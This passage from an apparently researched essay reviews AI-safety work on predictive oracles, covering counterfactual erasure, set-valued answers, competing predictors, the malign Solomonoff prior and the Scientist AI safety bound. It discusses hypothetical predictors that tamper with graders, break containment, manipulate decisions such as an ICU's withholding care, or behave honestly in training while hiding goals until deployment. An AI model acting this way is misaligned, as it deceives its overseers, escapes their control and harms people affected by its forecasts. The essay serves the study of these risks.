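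Rubi and Johannes make the same argument about two AI companies forecasting semiconductor prices, and conclude that the only stable forecasts are fixed points. They think that only a stronger counterfactual would fully prevent this, in which oracles don't exist and nobody can build them. But that world may be too different from ours to be useful, and nobody knows how to train for it, since no one can stage a training round in a world without oracles. It is also hard to define an oracle, since people make self-fulfilling forecasts without machines. As a milder version, Rubi and Johannes suggest forecasting what would happen if people instead read fixed probabilities from a simple replacement oracle.

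The commenter under Dai's post hinted at a more practical fix in which everyone uses the same random draw, so that all the forecasts are erased together. This works if the groups cooperate. If they draw independently, each with a 1-in-10 chance of erasure, two predictors' forecasts are erased together on average once in a hundred rounds, and ten predictors' forecasts once in ten billion.

### One round at a time, and no other channel

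Erasure separates a forecast from the outcome of its own round, but not from the outcomes of later rounds. If people read a forecast today and become more predictable as a result, next month's erased rounds will be easier to predict. So the argument also requires that training grade each forecast only on its own round.

It isn't always obvious whether a training method optimizes each round separately. A commenter called Ofer described one that replaces a model's parameters with random ones whenever it fails a round. Each replacement depends only on the current round, but a model lasts only if it keeps succeeding, so the method selects for models whose behaviour now makes later rounds easier. Dai replied that gradient descent shouldn't have this problem, because each update reduces the loss in the current round and so discourages sacrificing that round for later ones. Ofer agreed, but thought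 the worry might still apply to evolutionary methods. Christiano added that most algorithms in common use are known to end up optimizing each round separately, at least roughly.

The protected grader is harder to defend. The researcher Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical machine, so a capable enough system might tamper with it. He argued that making it hard to hack is the old plan of locking a dangerous AI in a box, and that the system inside would still be "looking for ways to hurt you". Dai first replied that a grader made of a memory buffer and a distance measure leaves very little to attack. Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't optimize for tampering, so the danger would have to come from aims the system had picked up in some other way.

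Dai then noticed that even a system designed to minimize the true distance between forecast and outcome, rather than the distance the grader reports, could do so by breaking out and changing the outcome. We want a system that minimizes its error while treating the outcome as beyond its influence, even when it isn't. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and amended the post to say so.

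That seems right for a system that searches for ways to lower its loss. The averaging predictor in Armstrong's simulation doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't compare actions. So erasure makes that kind of predictor much safer, but for a powerful searcher it removes only one incentive and leaves containment to guard against the others.

### Reporting a set

Heitzig's own proposal doesn't try to remove the oracle's influence. People consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answers, so he doesn't consider influence the problem. He worries that when a question has several fixed points, the oracle picks one, and a capable system could learn to use that choice. His oracle instead reports a set of probabilities determined by a rule laid down in advance.

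Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C. The empty set counts as a refusal to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline. Requiring only that f(C) be a member of C is too weak. The set of all probabilities always passes, and if 0.1 and 0.9 are both fixed points, {0.1} and {0.9} both pass too, so the oracle again has a choice between them.

Heitzig therefore considers what a reader might do with the answer. Someone told "0.1 or 0.9" may decide to believe 0.9 and act on that. A set is strongly self-consistent if

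C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The set contains exactly the chances that can result, depending on which part of the answer readers rely on.

Several sets can satisfy this equation, and the oracle reports the smallest, which is contained in all the others. To see that this set exists, let F(C) be the right-hand side. Enlarging C never shrinks F(C), because a larger C has more parts, so F has a least fixed point by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. If announcements have no effect, this set contains a single number, the ordinary forecast.

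To find it, we start with the empty set and apply F repeatedly. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the baseline is 0.4. If she hears a range with midpoint m and width w, her chance is

(1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.24w,

where g(m) is her chance after hearing the single number m. A wide range unsettles her and pulls the result towards 0.4. His formulas give these first steps:

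| What the founder goes by | Her chance of success |
|---|---|
| No answer | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.31 and 0.40 together | 0.27 |

The set now contains four numbers, and the next step covers every combination of them. In the end, the minimal answer is a filled range from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. The fixed point at 0.8 is unstable and separates the low outcomes from the high ones. Because the baseline is below 0.8, the process never reaches the optimistic outcomes.

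Heitzig also offers a version that treats all the single-number fixed points alike, starting from the baseline and every one of them. For the founder it gives everything from 0.10 to 0.90, which gives her very little information. Another variant allows only unbroken intervals. Here it gives 0.10 to 0.40, from the baseline to the fixed point she would reach from there.

The two main versions also affect her differently. By Heitzig's formulas, her chance of success is about 0.22 if the oracle announces the minimal answer, about 0.41 if it announces the even-handed one, and 0.40 if it refuses to answer. So the minimal rule, which gives the oracle no discretion, nearly halves her chance compared with a refusal. Removing the choice stops an oracle from steering towards an outcome, but the outcome can still be bad.

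Heitzig leaves open which version should be called canonical, so whoever builds the oracle has to choose one and decide whether to allow scattered points or only intervals. Heitzig suggests his rule for the Scientist AI design of Bengio and colleagues, where a separate program picks among fixed points by criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues leave the case of several interacting predictors to future work.

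A more serious gap is how to learn f. The rule needs the reaction to every part of every candidate answer, but only the reaction to the report the oracle actually made can be observed. Erased rounds might help to estimate the baseline, though people who know that an oracle has refused to answer may not behave like people who never asked. All other reactions have to be extrapolated. The final rule leaves no discretion, but its estimates could be wrong in ways that no outcome ever corrects, and a system with its own aims could use that freedom in the estimates to pursue them.

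### Making predictors compete

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* takes a third approach, for predictors that do search for a better score. The predictor first gives a separate forecast for each action people might take. If forecasts affect events only through those actions, a forecast conditional on one action can't change the outcome it predicts.

But it can still change which action people take. Hudson's example is an intensive care unit with a type of patient who has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the predictor forecasts honestly, the hospital gives the care, and the predictor's expected loss under the quadratic rule is 0.16. If it instead claims that 95% would die even with the care, the hospital withholds the care, and the predictor's accurate forecast of 90% deaths without care has an expected loss of only 0.09. The predictor scores better when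 the hospital withholds care and more patients die, because the outcome is then more predictable. An earlier impossibility result shows that with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the hospital always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson uses two predictors and rewards each with its own score minus the other's. Neither gains by making the world more predictable, because that helps both equally. Suppose one predictor falsely forecasts a 95% risk with care, the other correctly forecasts 20%, and the hospital uses the more hopeful forecast for each action. The hospital gives the care, and the false forecast has an expected loss of 0.72 against 0.16 for the correct one, so lying lowers a predictor's reward. A falsely hopeful forecast also loses, because the hospital acts on it and it proves inaccurate.

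Hudson trained models in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where they could benefit from influencing the decision. Without competition, the models became accurate about the chosen action but much less accurate across all the actions, and the user's results stopped improving early. When models competed, their accuracy across all the actions and the user's results both kept improving. Competition also removed manipulative behavior that a model had already learned.

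The proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities, and the guarantee covers only the choice among the listed actions. If a diner asks for a forecast about each restaurant but not each dish, the forecast could still affect what they order. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition gives the guarantee, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident.

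## Whether a system trained only to predict could acquire aims

When Christiano defended the protected grader, he left open the possibility that a predictor had picked up aims in some other way. Erasure and competition change what training rewards, but they don't determine what kind of program training produces, because a program can score well for reasons its developers never intended.

### From general skill to goals

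In an argument posted to LessWrong in 2022, the predictor is trained under nearly ideal conditions. The data are fixed, and nobody acts on the outputs until training is over, so manipulating people never improves the score. The trouble is that a predictor skilled enough to be useful will know that people read its forecasts once it is deployed, and will be able to work out what they would do with them.

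The post accepts that a predictor could know this without using it. But a general predictor already makes thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which computations to run and when to stop and answer, and training has shaped all of them to serve accuracy. If the predictor later becomes able to hack its hardware and get more computing power, it would naturally use that ability for accuracy too. At the extreme, a system that predicts a camera's images could seize the camera and feed it a blank picture forever. This argument is close to Yudkowsky's point that a system needs goals to decide how to think, but it adds that the goals come from training. The post offers this argument tentatively, as a default assumption.

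A critic in the comments replied, much as Dai had about erased rounds, that gradient descent weakens any part of the predictor that distorts a forecast to make later ones easier, and that later gains don't offset this.

The author answered that a goal-directed predictor would behave well throughout training. While weak, it would have no better way to be accurate than to predict honestly. Once it understood its situation, it would predict honestly so that training didn't change it, and wait for deployment. Its training record would look the same as a harmless predictor's. The author didn't know whether gradient descent would tend to produce the goal-directed predictor or the harmless one.

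The critic pointed out that a program could also fit the training data perfectly and then, once deployed, crash or display a picture of a paperclip, yet nobody expects training to produce such a program. A goal-directed predictor would also have to develop gradually. Before it could reliably tell training from deployment, it would sometimes mistake one for the other and distort a forecast, and training would correct it. The correction might teach it to hide its plans better, but having no such plans is a simpler way to avoid the error.

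The comparison with the paperclip program isn't quite fair, because displaying a paperclip never improves prediction. According to the 2022 argument, goal-directed reasoning does improve it, which is why training would produce such reasoning. The disagreement is about whether machinery that picks good computations would also pursue anything outside the computation.

### What such a goal would be about

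Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system that learns to predict what a person would do next probably would not acquire aims. No human has ever taken total control of humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a human.

Cohen and Hutter then consider a predictor with a part that chooses where to direct attention and whose goal is an accurate answer. To choose well, this part needs a model of what its choices lead to. A small model would cover only the current computation and end when the answer comes out. A larger one would also cover how the computation could affect the rest of the world through the hardware. Both fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a running program affects nothing outside until it produces its output. Cohen and Hutter expect the part to use the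 smaller model because it is simpler, and a part that relies on that model has no reason to try to affect the outside world.

A good predictor of people already has a model of the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter argue that this model isn't enough for a part of the predictor to compare its options, because it covers only the choice that part actually makes. The part would also have to work out the effects of choices it doesn't make, and connecting those choices to a machine on Earth takes extra rules. This seems right, but the rules might be short for a predictor that has read a great deal about computers.

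Cohen and Hutter also consider a predictor that behaves well until deployment. Since its training answers are accurate, some part of it must work out what a human would do. During training, the part with aims only has to pass those answers on unchanged, and they write that "a rock could do that". Training should therefore replace this part with something simpler, or reuse it for work that improves accuracy. The part can't easily protect itself, because with only one safe action available it has almost no control over how training changes it. Cohen and Hutter don't consider the argument conclusive. It works best if the part with aims is separate from the part that predicts. If the same machinery does both, as in the 2022 argument, training would tend to keep it, because it contributes to accuracy.

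Few experiments test this directly. In 2020 David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike gave learning systems simple tasks in which a system could improve its later scores by changing the data it would meet. When the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the best-scoring learners, the systems began to do this, even though the inner training rewarded only immediate results. That fits Treutlein and Hudson's warning about selecting among learning algorithms. There seem to be no recent experiments that train a pure predictor and check whether it learns to shift what it predicts. Bengio and colleagues cite many reports of current models deceiving people or resisting shutdown, but developers had trained those models further to act as assistants, so the reports can't show what prediction alone would have produced.

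### Agents inside the hypotheses

Solomonoff induction is an ideal predictor that nobody trains, so arguments about gradients don't apply to it. But some of the programs it includes describe whole worlds, and some of those worlds have inhabitants with aims. In 2016 Christiano argued that such inhabitants could gain control over part of the prediction, which is known as the malign prior argument.

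Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses the example of a system that predicts what a certain person will type next. Many programs would predict the typing correctly, and two matter most here.

| Program | What it has to specify |
|---|---|
| Simulates our world | Our laws of physics, our starting conditions, and where in our world the typing happens |
| Simulates a world whose inhabitants simulate ours | That world's laws, its starting conditions, and where in it the inhabitants put their output |

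The program for the other world doesn't have to describe the inhabitants, their computers or their plans, because all of these develop as the program runs. It would take enormously longer to run than the direct program, but a program's weight in the universal prior depends only on its length. If the program for the other world is ten bits shorter than the direct one, it gets 1,024 times the weight.

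Simulators who wanted influence would simulate our world faithfully for a long time, to keep their weight in the prediction, and then alter the simulation when a decision here mattered to them. In Xu's example, the decision is which program to write and run next, and the simulators could bias the forecast towards one that serves their values. Xu argues that this switch need not make the predicting program longer, because the simulators live inside the program and decide to switch themselves, so nobody has to write the switch into it.

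It isn't obvious why the detour would save any bits. Xu guesses that a world with intelligent inhabitants takes only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify, based partly on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a very short rule. The observations behind an important decision would take up at least a million bytes. But both programs have to account for those observations, so the small size of the other world doesn't by itself show that the detour saves bits.

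Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) gives a better reason. The universal prior includes no assumption that the data come from a predictor's sensors. They could equally come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the direct program needs bits to specify an inhabited planet and a sensor there. Simulators would select only observations that reach decision makers, so their program does most of this without extra bits. The question is then roughly whether specifying the other world's physics takes fewer bits than specifying the observer directly.

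Wyeth had previously rejected the argument on the grounds that if the ideal predictor takes the simulation hypothesis seriously, so should we, and then nobody is attacking anything. But we know that any predictor is part of the world it predicts, and Solomonoff induction doesn't start from that knowledge. Its surprise at finding its data inside a robot could lead it to give the simulators too much weight. This changed Wyeth's mind only in part, because the simulators would still face many obstacles:

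- Their world has to be simple, yet produce intelligent life fairly early, since pointing to a very late time may cost many bits.
- They need a lot of computing power, and they have to care about influencing worlds they can never visit.
- If several such civilizations exist, they may have to coordinate, though none of them can compute the universal prior.
- Our world has to be computable, and the predictor here has to be able to reason about them.

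The predictor also gives the simulators less weight each time they might have intervened but didn't. Dai pointed out that they could keep restarting their simulations from an untouched copy. Wyeth replied that a program must also specify when the intervention happens, and few moments have short descriptions, so the predictor should eventually stop expecting an intervention. That could still take many years. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, and isn't sure the question matters for real systems.

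Cohen and Hutter are more dismissive. If the simulators pick at random from important and exploitable worlds, a program could pick from the same worlds without the simulators. That program would have to describe what makes a world important and exploitable. Christiano's argument works only if that description is longer than the description of a simple world whose inhabitants work it out for themselves. Cohen and Hutter think this is very unlikely, and add that if it were true, we should believe that something like a demon has been feeding us our lifetime of observations. Nobody has written either program, so the disagreement rests on intuitions about their lengths.

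A reviewer of Xu's post thought the problem would extend beyond Solomonoff induction to any powerful system that favours simple explanations of its own observations and can reason about which civilizations would simulate it. Such a system would only need to estimate what the other world's inhabitants want, without running that world in full.

### Why a small total error is not enough

In the comments on Wyeth's post, one user proposed a computable version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. This version keeps the limit on total error, which the user took as a reason to trust it. Another user replied that a program with aims can stay well within that limit and choose when to make its errors.

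The arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose only two hypotheses remain, the true source and a simulated world whose program is ten bits shorter. They agree on a million observations in a row, so their relative weights stay the same. The next observation bears on a decision the simulators care about. The true source gives the actual outcome probability 1, and the simulators' program gives it 0. The mixture gives it 1/1,025, for a loss of about ten bits. The simulators' hypothesis is then ruled out, and the predictor never makes another mistake.

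The predictor's total excess loss over all time is ten bits. The two weights add up to at most one, so the true source's starting weight was at most 1/1,025. The limit on the loss was therefore at least ten bits, and the predictor stayed within it. If the true source takes 1,000 bits to write down, the limit allows a hundred such errors. A ten-bit loss may be trivial in a forecast of tomorrow's rain but disastrous in a forecast of whether a new machine is safe to switch on.

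The limit also applies only to forecasts that someone can compare with an outcome. If a false forecast leads people to reject an option, they never find out what would have happened, so the predictor receives no penalty for the error.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, try to build a predictor whose training neither rewards nor penalizes it for the effects of its forecasts. Most of the group belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads. In their design, a Predictor estimates probabilities, and separate code called the Scaffold controls what is released.

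The training data record most text as somebody's claim, so the Predictor has to explain why, for example, the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. One candidate explanation must always be that the claim is true, so training draws on the Predictor's judgement of whether the claim is true as well as its knowledge of what people say. The paper treats text that expresses human drives in the same way, as something to explain rather than continue. How well this works has to be tested, and the paper lists it as an assumption.

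The dataset stays fixed during a training run. Together with a prior that favours short descriptions, it determines one correct set of probabilities, the Bayesian posterior, and the training loss is zero only when the Predictor's probabilities match it. Consequence-invariant training means that no training signal depends on the effects of deployed predictions. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as saving several versions of the Predictor and keeping the one that did best after deployment. Developers may still add later observations to the dataset for a new run.

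The paper also defines this formally. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled twin in the same way, for any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. In one example, a counter moves left or right at each step, and if the predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the counter will move right, that becomes the true probability. A predictor with left-right symmetry can drive the counter towards 0, which is its own mirror image, but it can't drive the counter towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5. The symmetry therefore rules out many targets but not all.

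Deployed forecasts count as interventions, which the Predictor can treat like any other cause. In the bank example, someone can ask for the chance of a run if the newspaper prints 50%, and an accurate Predictor gives 47.6%. The Scaffold uses such answers to find the fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The published forecast still influences the bank, but the Scaffold chooses it by criteria written in code that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. If there is no fixed point, it can choose the forecast with the smallest mismatch. A Guardrail also uses the Predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

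### The safety bound

Training could still produce a bad Predictor by accident. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

We define the two factors by sorting all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

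The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times its starting value, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the inequality. The proof assumes that a finite C_bad exists, and the paper argues, but does not prove, that the two factors are small.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a Guardrail watches over a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 messages per user. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. According to the paper, the 1% is illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the 10^−20,000 figure depends entirely on that assumption. A Predictor that systematically underrates one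 kind of message could make thousands of these errors for a single reason, and so could a Predictor with an aim. The paper's appendix includes the caveat that harmful Predictors could be much less rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors vary widely with little increase in loss.

The authors argue that C_bad should be small because training gets no signal about consequences, and could favour dangerous Predictors only through an accidental link with something it does reward. According to the 2022 argument, goal-directed reasoning could provide such a link. If it is a good way to become accurate, training may favour it without rewarding its effects on the world. This reason to expect a large C_bad remains even under consequence-invariance, which removes a different one.

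The malign prior argument raises a different problem, because the theorem relies on the posterior's own estimates of danger. The paper argues in reply that if a malicious agent dominated the posterior, people could find it by asking for explanations. The posterior would also predict the agent's harms, so the Guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply fits an agent in our own world better than it fits simulators, because a hypothesis in which simulators make a dangerous program look harmless may predict no harm. The paper separately assumes that the posterior is safe enough when used behind the Guardrail.

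The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes from a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, an engineered prior or dataset, interacting Predictors, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The paper itself gives no estimate of that chance and states that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

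One proposed test is to train many Predictors from different random starts, then search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, while finding none would be weaker evidence, because random networks so rarely predict well that researchers can't simply sample the low-loss bands that matter most.
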